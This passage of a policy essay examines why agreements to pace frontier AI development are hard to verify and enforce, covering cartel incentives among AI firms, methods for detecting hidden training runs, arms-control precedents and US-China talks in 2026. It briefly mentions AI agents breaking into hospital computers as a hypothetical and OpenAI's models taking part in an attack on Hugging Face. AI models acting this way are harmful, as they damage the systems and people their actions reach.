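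In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), a study of international cartels, Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand shifted were less likely to break up. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, a producer that sold more than its share had to buy from one that had sold less. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse, although retaliation may have been a symptom of trouble as well as a cause. This is a bad sign for an AI pact enforced only by the threat to resume racing. AI firms could also compensate one another, perhaps by giving computing power to whichever firm had waited longest, but such transfers between rivals would make the agreement look even more like a cartel.

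### Hidden training and impatient investors

When an oil producer exceeds its cartel quota, the buyers of its extra barrels can expose it, whereas a training run has no customers until the firm releases the model. A very large run would still be hard to hide from evaluators inside the firm, because it needs electricity, chips and staff. But a firm could also make progress through many smaller experiments, or describe a forbidden run as ordinary product work.

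How much this matters depends on how patient the firms are. Suppose the payoffs in the first table are yearly profits. If both firms hold back, each earns 3 a year. A firm that secretly cheats earns 4 a year until its rival finds out, then 2 a year once both are racing. Compared with holding back, it gains 1 for every year before discovery and loses 1 for every year after. If it discounts future profits at 15 per cent a year, cheating pays only if it can stay hidden for about five years; at 100 per cent, it needs to stay hidden for only one.

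A company that will run out of money unless it impresses investors within months may behave as if its discount rate were 100 per cent, though no ordinary company uses a rate that high. The 2011 study found that changes in firms' own discount rates affected how long cartels lasted, while market interest rates did not. So the weakest member could bring down an agreement in good times as well as bad. Google can pay for its research out of advertising profits, but Anthropic and OpenAI depend much more on outside investors, who like to see a model that beats everyone else's.

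This example also makes the agreement look easier to sustain, because the cheating firm keeps no advantage once its rival finds out. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lead remains valuable, so secrecy can ruin an agreement much sooner. And if the hidden run produced AGI, there might be no later years in which the cheating firm would lose anything.

Stock market listings add to the pressure. Anthropic appears to have filed confidential draft papers for a listing by June 2026, according to an account of a copyright suit on the news site Eagle Country, and a company preparing to sell shares has a strong reason to show fast growth. OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 removed some of this pressure, though only for a while. A listing could also make promises more reliable, because listed companies must publish their accounts every quarter and can be sued for misleading shareholders. If a listed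 company announced a waiting period and secretly ignored it, shareholders could sue when the truth came out and the share price fell, though they might welcome the cheating until then.

### Contracts, auditors and suppliers

Firms could try to make up for the lack of an enforcer with contracts. Two of them could agree to admit the same evaluators and deposit money that either would lose by refusing. A court would probably enforce that, because access for evaluators restricts nothing that customers buy. A contract to slow down would be much weaker, even if it were legal. If a firm could gain $20 billion by cheating and had a 50 per cent chance of being caught, the deposit would have to exceed $40 billion to deter it. American courts refuse to enforce penalties that go far beyond a reasonable estimate of the other side's loss, and a rival would struggle to prove a loss of that size. A lawsuit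 could also easily last longer than the lead gained by cheating.

Auditors are better at detecting cheating than at punishing it, but detection can be enough to keep an agreement going. A European cartel in organic peroxides, chemicals used to make plastics, lasted from 1971 to 1999. In its later years a Swiss consultancy, AC-Treuhand, collected and checked the members' sales figures. An AI evaluator could do something similar by telling each firm only whether the others had kept the rules. This would protect trade secrets and reveal less of the information that worries competition lawyers. However, the European Commission fined AC-Treuhand as well as the manufacturers, so METR and other evaluators would need to be sure an agreement was lawful before they helped to police it.

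Suppliers could seriously hurt a firm that broke its word if they refused it chips or computing power, but many have little reason to. Nvidia, for example, makes more money when everyone races. Google supplies computing power to Anthropic but also competes with it, so a refusal would look like sabotage. A chip company that organised a slowdown among its customers would also take a legal risk. In 2015 an appeals court held Apple liable for organising an agreement between book publishers to raise e-book prices, although Apple was a retailer, not a publisher. Nvidia also could not stop Google, which designs its own AI chips. TSMC makes the chips for both, so it has more power over the race than any other supplier, but using that power would mean turning away some of its best customers.

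## Whether states' enforcement powers make up for their distrust

Governments can license, search and punish their own firms, but nobody can do this to the United States or China. A government's power over its own firms does not help one great power punish another, yet this is usually the power people have in mind when they say that states could enforce an agreement on AI.

### Why control over firms does not reassure a rival

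A government that controls its firms can keep a promise to hold them back, but its rival still has to believe that it will. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Beijing intends to keep an agreement, and that if it does, its firms will obey only half the time. The chance that China holds back is then 30 per cent. Perfect control over its firms would raise the chance to 60 per cent, still short of the two-thirds that Washington would need in the stag hunt where mutual restraint is worth 5. To reach two-thirds, Washington would have to become more confident about Beijing's intentions or be able to catch it cheating.

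The US government's power over its own firms is in little doubt. In August 2026, two months after the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's Fable 5, senators complained that officials could restrict American models without notice and under requirements that were not public, according to Senator Warner's office (2026).

China's regulators are harder to judge. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, warns that they can lack the independence, power or incentives to uphold national law consistently, let alone a treaty. It also cites a hopeful precedent in the workable system of checks at China's civil nuclear sites, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects alongside two Chinese bodies within Party-led ministries.

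Existing AI rules give a foreign government little evidence that firms are complying. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the European, American and British approaches all relied on firms to report their own computing, with no independent technical check. *Verification of Frontier AI* (United Nations, 2025) likewise argues, about audits in the EU, the United States and China, that self-reporting is no substitute for outside oversight. A rival government would also have to worry that the regulator was helping the firm to cheat.

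### How a rival could check

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks: tracking new AI chips, finding existing ones, and making sure that monitored chips aren't used for anything forbidden. The table compares the main methods. Its readiness ratings draw on Ansari and on *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

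| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | New chips that go astray | Chips sold before tracking began | Trade data now, registries soon | Size of a country's chip stock |
| Satellites and electricity records | Large undeclared data centres | Small sites, and what any site is doing | Now | Few |
| Data-centre inspection | Extra chips or altered wiring at a known site | Hidden sites, activity between visits | Now | Layout, capacity and other work on site |
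| Power meters and network taps | Forbidden training at a known site | Hidden sites, well-disguised work | Prototypes | Timing and scale of experiments |
| Meters built into chips | How much computing each chip does | Older chips | Years away | Models, data and code, if security fails |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret sites and orders | Small, loyal teams | Now | Whatever the staff know |
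| Intelligence gathering | Potentially anything | Unknown | Now | Potentially anything |

**Chip accounting** follows each chip from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because so few companies make advanced chips, but older chips are harder to trace. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It could attribute another 1.1 million only to China in general, and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for, enough for ten data centres of 100,000 chips each. Epoch has located the sites of only 15 per cent of the chips.

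Chips could help to prove their own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question, and the chip signs a reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. The reply doesn't show what the chip is computing, and a chip at a hidden site can fail to reply, although that would at least show that it was missing.

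Satellites are good at finding large data centres because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs an array of cooling towers, which looks odd beside such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. One automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites, because there are so many more of them. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

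These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. If a government were, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. How much this matters depends on where the cap on training is set. A site with 10,000 H100s could reach the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ operations in a little over a day, but would need about three years to reach the cap of 10²⁷ in two other proposals. A stricter cap leaves a wider margin of safety but is far harder to police.

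*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. If tracking works, no new chips can reach a secret data centre, so states need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start.

Inspecting a known data centre requires no new technology. Inspectors can count the chips, check how they are wired together and look for tampering. But they can't see what the chips are computing, and a forbidden run could start after they leave.

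**Monitoring the workload** would fill that gap. When thousands of chips train a model together, they typically compute and exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) showed that a meter outside the chips could detect training from this pattern, even when the training was hidden among the ordinary work of answering users' requests. In long training runs, this method caught most attempts at disguise within a day. The result applies to synchronous training, so a developer might escape detection by letting the chips fall out of step, though this would probably slow the training.

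Another approach is to record the data that passes between chips, rerun a random sample on computers that both sides trust, and check the results against what the developer declared. If a developer had falsified 1 per cent of its records, rerunning 300 pieces chosen at random would expose it about 95 per cent of the time, so inspectors wouldn't need to repeat the whole run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a way to record the data between chips, but does not address undeclared computers.

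The hardware is at an early stage. Amodo, an engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot on a single rack of chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such systems and publishes its results, including the failures.

**Meters built into the chips** could be more precise. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's software. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began now, they would be widespread in 2032 at the earliest.

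Whistleblower programmes don't require new chips, and Baker and colleagues call them relatively simple and ready to use. But they say the programmes' effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 200 such people has an 87 per cent chance of exposure that year, and one with 20 has an 18 per cent chance. A government running a secret project would choose loyal people, and would need fewer of them as AI takes over more of the research. Interviews have similar limits, since they reveal a violation only if someone lies unconvincingly.

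Intelligence agencies can look for violations without anyone's permission. But they have difficulty showing others what they find, because publishing an intercepted message reveals to the other side which channel to stop using. The accused government can then claim the evidence was invented.

Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually combine these methods into six largely independent layers, each able to verify compliance by itself. Until the technical layers improve, they expect that a determined state could evade them. Sixteen months later, Chinese and Western researchers still described the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing more testing (Shih, Song and colleagues, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, 2026). So for now, an agreement would depend mainly on inspectors, informants and spies, the methods that expose the most.

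### Why enough monitoring may be too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that distrust alone doesn't prevent arms control, because a state that fears cheating can ask for inspections. But the inspectors will also see other things, which their government can use in a war or an arms race.

In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches it. Each round, secret arming succeeds with probability λ. If it doesn't, the other state detects the attempt with probability τ. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the first state can be induced to keep the agreement if

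[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*.

*S* is the largest reward the agreement can offer the state for complying, *G* is what the state gains by arming successfully rather than being punished, and *k* is the cost of trying to arm. The left side is the reward it can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its temptation to cheat. If λ is 0.1, *S* is 10, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1, the other state must detect an attempt at least 44 per cent of the time.

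Inspections can also reveal too much. As they become more revealing, the inspecting state learns more about how to attack or outbuild the other, until it would rather use this knowledge than keep the agreement. If that happens at a detection rate of 60 per cent, both sides will accept inspections that catch between 44 and 60 per cent of attempts to cheat.

AI may need a higher rate than most weapons because a secret AI project, unlike a secret arms programme, might pay for itself by helping a government run its economy or armed forces. If *k* is −1, meaning a gain of 1 instead of a cost of 1, the required rate rises to 67 per cent. That is above the ceiling, so the two states can't agree on any inspections, even if both would prefer an agreement to a race.

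Without the ceiling, the states in Coe and Vaynman's model can always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat, because they can make detection as likely as necessary. But this depends on both sides having something to gain. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a state expecting a decisive and lasting lead in AI would have no reason to accept monitoring.

Iraq shows how badly the trade-off can end. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at his palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible both for hiding weapons programmes and for protecting Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams, so Iraq had good reason to keep inspectors out even when it had no weapons to hide. American officials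 took the obstruction as evidence of weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

A similar misunderstanding could easily arise over a data centre. Daley notes that someone checking the size of a training run might also learn how fast a country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its research. A government might refuse access to keep any of this secret. Its rival would then become more suspicious and ask to see more.

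Better technology doesn't necessarily help, because an AI system that is good at spotting forbidden training in electricity records is probably also good at extracting secrets from them. A government also has to consider what its rival's future systems might find in records it hands over today. A leak could do more harm than in past arms control, because a stolen AI model is ready to use, while a missile still had to be built from stolen plans.

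The solution would be monitoring that reveals only whether the other side has complied. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes special-purpose hardware in each data centre, together with a jointly verified data centre that would analyse sensitive records and, ideally, release only a verdict. Daley wants the inspected side to be able to check what the monitors collected and kept, but he says it is conjecture whether this can work against a state determined to learn more.

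### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their largest warships. They had no inspectors, but battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear about a new one. Spies couldn't detect a ship that was slightly too heavy, but a little extra weight hardly mattered. Together with a later treaty in London, the agreement held back competition in large warships until the mid-1930s, though the powers kept spending on other arms.

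The states failed to agree on limits for aircraft and armies. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so each side would have needed inspectors inside the other's industry. Such inspections had worked in defeated Germany. Britain would not accept them at home, partly because they would have revealed how small its stocks of war material were. France might then have stopped believing that Britain could defend it.

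A data centre with 100,000 chips is expensive, slow to build and visible from above, so the United States and China could agree to stop building them and use satellites to check, without admitting inspectors. But satellites can't show whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a forbidden model. New software can also make an old data centre much more capable without changing its appearance. The National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that treaties built on counting and capping weapons don't suit it. This is a fair description of AI models, but states can still count chips.

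### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a better precedent for two suspicious rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based intermediate-range missiles, which were small and mobile, so satellites could not keep track of them.

In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the Americans proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviets refused, and the Americans eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into the most secret American factories. In the second round, the two sides narrowed the inspections. The new American plan gave inspectors access to only one production site, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of a permitted one. The Soviet leadership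 had also decided that its generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

Inspectors had to distinguish two missiles that looked the same from outside, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), they did so by measuring neutrons from the warheads. There is no equivalent measurement for identifying a dangerous AI model. The closest is a power meter that distinguishes training from other work, but the size of a training run does not reliably indicate whether the resulting model is dangerous.

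The negotiators knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, and they accepted this. In 1963 the same two governments had failed to make such a compromise over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, though, as Daley says, neither number came from the science. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. Negotiators on AI would similarly have to decide how large a secret training run they could tolerate.

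The INF Treaty lasted three decades, but its inspections stopped in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile and withdrew in 2019. In 2023 Russia suspended its part in the transparency arrangements of New START, the main remaining nuclear treaty between them, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. Good inspections made an agreement between enemies possible, but neither country could make the other stay in it.

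### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and now has more than 180 members. It bans an entire class of weapons but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union, which had helped to write it, then expanded its secret programme to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the government blamed on bad meat. Other members could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when one of its senior scientists defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

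This is the clearest case of a state that had all the domestic power it needed to keep a promise and used that power to break it. It also shows the limits of relying on insiders to reveal violations, since no senior insider did so for 14 years after the treaty took effect.

Members later tried to add inspections and failed, partly because of disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls. The technology made these disputes harder to settle. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how technologies with both civilian and military uses affect arms control. Daley uses it to explain the convention's difficulties, noting that the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, in a factory full of valuable processes unrelated to weapons.

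Small AI projects are similarly hard to detect. A few hundred chips can sit in an ordinary building, and research on better algorithms may leave no physical trace. Frontier training is still easier to find because it needs far more equipment than a germ laboratory. If it stops needing so much, an AI treaty will become less like the naval agreement and more like the Biological Weapons Convention. An agreement with many members and no inspectors would then offer its honest members very little protection.

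### What a state can do about cheating

A state that catches another cheating can impose sanctions, arm itself or attack. Coe and Vaynman treat all three as equivalent in their model, since in each case the state gives something up to preserve its relative power. In practice the choice matters a lot, because the evidence of cheating will often be uncertain.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a country is cheating, and that a monitoring system would raise an alarm for 90 per cent of cheats and 5 per cent of honest countries. If the alarm goes off, there is a one-in-three chance that the country is honest. That would justify another inspection but hardly a missile strike. In April 2026 Ansari could find no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms, so negotiators don't yet know what the real figure would be.

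Daley suggests starting with closer inspections and then suspending market access. The United States already restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, so it can't threaten to withhold those chips as a sanction. As a possible solution, Baker and colleagues mention replacing some blanket bans with narrower rules if the United States could verify how exported chips were used. Complying would then give China a supply of chips, which it could lose by cheating. The chips would also give China more computing power if it did cheat, so the monitoring would have to work before the bans were loosened.

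States could punish violations faster if chips needed regular electronic permission to keep running. If a country broke the agreement, the others could let its permission lapse. Engineers would need years to make this secure, and few governments would let foreigners switch off their data centres. The states could require every member's consent before disabling any chips, but then the country accused of cheating could refuse.

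The simplest response to cheating is to resume racing, which needs no treaty body and no consent. As with firms, this deters cheating only if the honest side finds out soon enough. If a training run lasts 100 days and a power meter exposes it on day two, a rival has more than three months to respond. If spies find a hidden site a year later, the finished model may already be in use to develop its successor. The threat to resume racing is also stronger when it comes from the country with more chips, so a Chinese threat might worry Washington less than an American one would worry Beijing.

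States can go further and threaten to sabotage a rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that this threat already deters any state from openly bidding for dominance. Sabotage may be the only punishment severe enough to deter a great power on the verge of superintelligence. It would also do the most damage if the intelligence behind it were as wrong as it was about Iraq's weapons.

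### When the government exempts itself

A government might enforce an agreement strictly on its companies but exempt its own soldiers and spies. Governments make such exceptions openly. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. When the United States accepted wider IAEA inspections, it kept the right to exclude activities of direct national security significance. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how that pledge would work.

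Strong domestic enforcement could make this problem worse. A government with a register of every large cluster would know which chips to requisition for a secret project. Closing down private research would also free engineers to staff that project. A rival government would see the companies stop but could not tell whether the work had stopped too. The people best placed to reveal that it had continued would be government employees with security clearances, who would risk prison for talking.

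A rival would therefore most want to inspect military data centres, where inspections also expose the most. An agreement could reduce this difficulty by allowing each country a fixed number of unmonitored chips and counting all the others. Whether this is safe again depends on the cap on training runs. A thousand H100s would need about 30 years to reach 10²⁷ operations, so exempting that many would do little harm at first under the looser proposals. Under the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴, they could finish a forbidden run in 12 days. Better algorithms would eventually undermine even the looser cap, and a military laboratory could use its thousand unmonitored chips to develop them.

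## What talks between governments have produced

Governments have held summits on the dangers of advanced AI since November 2023 but have not yet agreed on any limit to what a developer may build. An agreement needs terms, verification, enforcement and a way to deal with newcomers, and the talks have so far produced only loose terms.

### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park, and the next three were in South Korea, France and India. Each ended with a declaration that governments could choose whether to sign.

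| Summit | Countries that signed | Did the US sign? | Did China sign? | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | AI might cause catastrophic harm, and governments should study the risks together |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 | Yes | No | Governments should work out which risks are too severe to accept |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | No | Yes | AI should be open, inclusive and sustainable |
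| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 | Yes | Yes | More countries should share the benefits of AI, through voluntary projects |

None of these declarations was binding, and they required so little that a government would have found it hard to break them. The most specific promises at any of the summits were the commitments companies made at Seoul.

The summits helped governments learn about AI. After Bletchley, a large group of scientists began writing a regular international report on the risks, and Britain and the United States set up institutes to test new models. But companies gave the institutes access voluntarily, and each institute worked for its own government, so a Chinese official could not use them to find out what an American firm was training.

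The texts became weaker as more countries signed, but the extra signatures were probably not the main reason. The 28 countries at Bletchley included both main rivals, and their declaration still used the word "catastrophic". By the time of the Paris summit, Trump had returned to office, and his vice-president, JD Vance, told the delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. Later hosts also moved the focus away from safety. Britain had called its meeting a safety summit, but France called its own an action summit, and India chose the word "impact".

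Britain refused to sign in Paris for nearly the opposite reason from the Americans. It thought the declaration dealt too little with national security and was unclear about how countries would govern AI together. A vague text can therefore lose the support of a government that wanted a stronger one. The United States did sign in New Delhi, where signing required nothing of it.

If the number of countries were the main obstacle, the United States and China should have done much better when they met alone.

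### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two governments issued no joint statement, and no second round appears to have followed while Biden was president.

In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was clear, because everybody knows what a nuclear launch is, and easy to make, because neither leader wanted a machine to make that decision. It would be very hard for outsiders to check, because they would have to inspect the most secret command systems in the world. The promise did not affect the race between AI developers.

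Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the US and Chinese governments announced new channels for consultation. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists gathered by Stanford's DigiChina project considered the channels' promise uncertain. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals of any kind. Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) was more hopeful, saying the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue between the two countries.

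The visit's ceremonies were friendly, but there was distrust on both sides. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had written a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). When news of a formal AI dialogue came out in July, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times (2026) reported. China had just announced AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world.

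### The September agreement

Xi came to Washington in September 2026, less than two weeks after Amodei's call to pace the frontier. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the separate accounts they published. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese government announced an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in" November.

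Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for all of it, including the chatbots people already have, so the dialogue is not specifically about the kind of superintelligence that worries supporters of a treaty. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but the Chinese text did not use it. The difference in names does no harm while the two sides have only promised to talk. If they were limiting something, they would need to agree on what to call it and exactly what it included.

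The two governments also disagree about who should make the rules. Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A month later, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called on the two countries to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, 2026, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*). China would like a system that other countries can join, perhaps because many of them would take its side. The United States prefers to keep the talks between the two governments and has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Even if the two agreed on terms for themselves, they would still have to decide what to do about other countries.

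The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described Xi urging safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted. Xi's position is what one would expect from the country that is behind in the race. But "human control" is easy to call for, and Xi does not appear to have offered any specific limits.

### What an incident channel can do

Some have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Stan reports that the United States first proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, but the White House's account does not define an incident. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

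A channel like this could still prevent a disaster. Suppose that AI agents from a Chinese company break into the computers of American hospitals, and officials in Washington think there is an even chance that the Chinese government ordered the attack. They expect that government to warn them 80 per cent of the time if the attack was an accident, and to send a false warning 40 per cent of the time if it was deliberate. A warning would then lower their estimate of the chance that the attack was deliberate from one-half to one-third.

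If no warning comes, though, the chance rises to three-quarters. Once a channel exists, a silent government looks guilty, even if it is silent only because it doesn't know what has happened. OpenAI did not recognise its own models' part in the attack on Hugging Face until Hugging Face disclosed the attack. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Washington could not have sent a warning in time, because OpenAI did not yet know its models were involved. The channel will work much better if both governments first require their companies to report incidents quickly.

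Each government will also have reasons to keep quiet. A useful warning would describe what the model did and how it got out, which would reveal its abilities and its developer's weaknesses to a rival. A channel is also useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and he declined.

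The channel for reporting accidents does not limit how fast either government can train its models. If both sides use it honestly for a few years, each may come to trust the other more, which would make a later agreement easier.

### The exchange due in November

The September texts speak of a "next" exchange because there had already been one. China's commerce ministry said that the two countries held their first AI dialogue during trade talks just before the summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). (It was the first within those trade talks. The Geneva meeting had taken place two years earlier.)

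On 10 November, Treasury secretary Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen later that month would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These plans included no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted.

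It is not clear whether the exchange took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, in an hour-long meeting that also had to cover farm exports, tariffs, oil shipments and Iran. Officials may have counted that discussion as the exchange, or may have met privately. But by early December neither government seems to have announced a separate session, published any testing methods or said that the incident channel was working.

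Sharing test methods would be a modest gain. If American and Chinese engineers tested for the same dangers in the same way, each government would better understand what the other meant when it called a model safe. This would not allow verification, because each side would still test its own models and report whatever it wanted. Sharing the best tests might also be awkward, because a method for finding out whether a model can break into a power grid also shows how to train one to do so.

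### The understanding on military AI

The most definite result from Shenzhen concerns weapons. After the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing two different promises. He first spoke of "any military decisions that SI makes", then said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

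Under the second version, an officer could launch 500 drones and let them choose their own targets for the next six hours. This would keep the promise because a human was involved when the operation began, even though software made every decision to kill. The first version would require someone to take part in choosing each target. Bessent did not say which version the leaders had in mind, whether "major" operations include cyberattacks, or whether the rule covers missile defenses that fire too quickly for anyone to approve each shot.

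Bessent's account is also nearly the only one available. Xi called in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), so he presumably accepts the general idea. But Beijing or the next American president could easily interpret an unwritten understanding differently.

The Lima statement on nuclear weapons was narrower and clearer than the Shenzhen understanding, which could affect many more decisions but would be harder to check even if both sides wrote it down. An inspector can't tell by looking at a drone whether a person approves its targets, and the owner could change this with a software update after the inspection.

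Trump also told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The article looks machine-written, so its wording may not be exact, but its account fits what Trump said in September, when he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

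### Chips and smugglers

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in other countries' data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. In the interview where he praised the military understanding, Bessent said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

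An American official can consistently want both the controls, which keep China behind, and the talks, which reduce the chance of an accident in the meantime. But the controls also give Beijing a reason to distrust the talks, and according to Asia Times, the consensus in China is that more curbs will only push its firms to become self-sufficient. If the firms succeed, Washington will lose both its main way of slowing China and the best thing it had to offer in a negotiation.

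Nvidia's H200 is the best chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence. Bessent said the companies had ordered few H200s while they tried to build their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind.

American policy on which chips China may buy has also been hard to follow. On 8 December 2025, US prosecutors announced a case against a network accused of smuggling, or trying to smuggle, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China, including H200s. On the same day, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to China.

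Smuggling would complicate a treaty that counted chips. China would have to declare every chip in the country, including smuggled ones. Chinese officials would be tempted to leave those out, because declaring them could expose the buyers and help American prosecutors find the sellers. But American agencies have their own estimates of how many chips smugglers have moved, so they would notice the gap at once and accuse China of cheating just as the treaty began. The obvious solution is an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date, though Congress might object to rewarding people who broke the export rules.

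The AI dialogue is also tied more directly to trade, because it began inside the trade talks and the Treasury secretary has been its main American spokesman. This gives it a regular meeting and the attention of people close to both presidents, but it also means that a quarrel about tariffs could end it. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). China has broken off useful talks over a separate issue before. In 2022 it cancelled military talks and suspended climate talks with the United States because Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan.

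### A first stage or a dead end

Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, argued before the September summit that an agreement with real force is nearly impossible under present conditions. It thinks the United States has no incentive to accept international limits, because it can regulate its own companies if it wants to, and that China cannot accept inspectors who need access to confidential models and training methods. International bodies can't force either of them, and a body that decides by consensus tends to adopt only what its least willing member will accept. Governments also know much less than the companies do. The EU set aside €1 billion to enforce its AI Act, while the largest cloud companies planned to invest about $527 billion in 2026. Countries increasingly disagree even about what counts as evidence. Chatham House concludes that serious rules may come only after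 a crisis, when doing nothing has become worse than cooperating.

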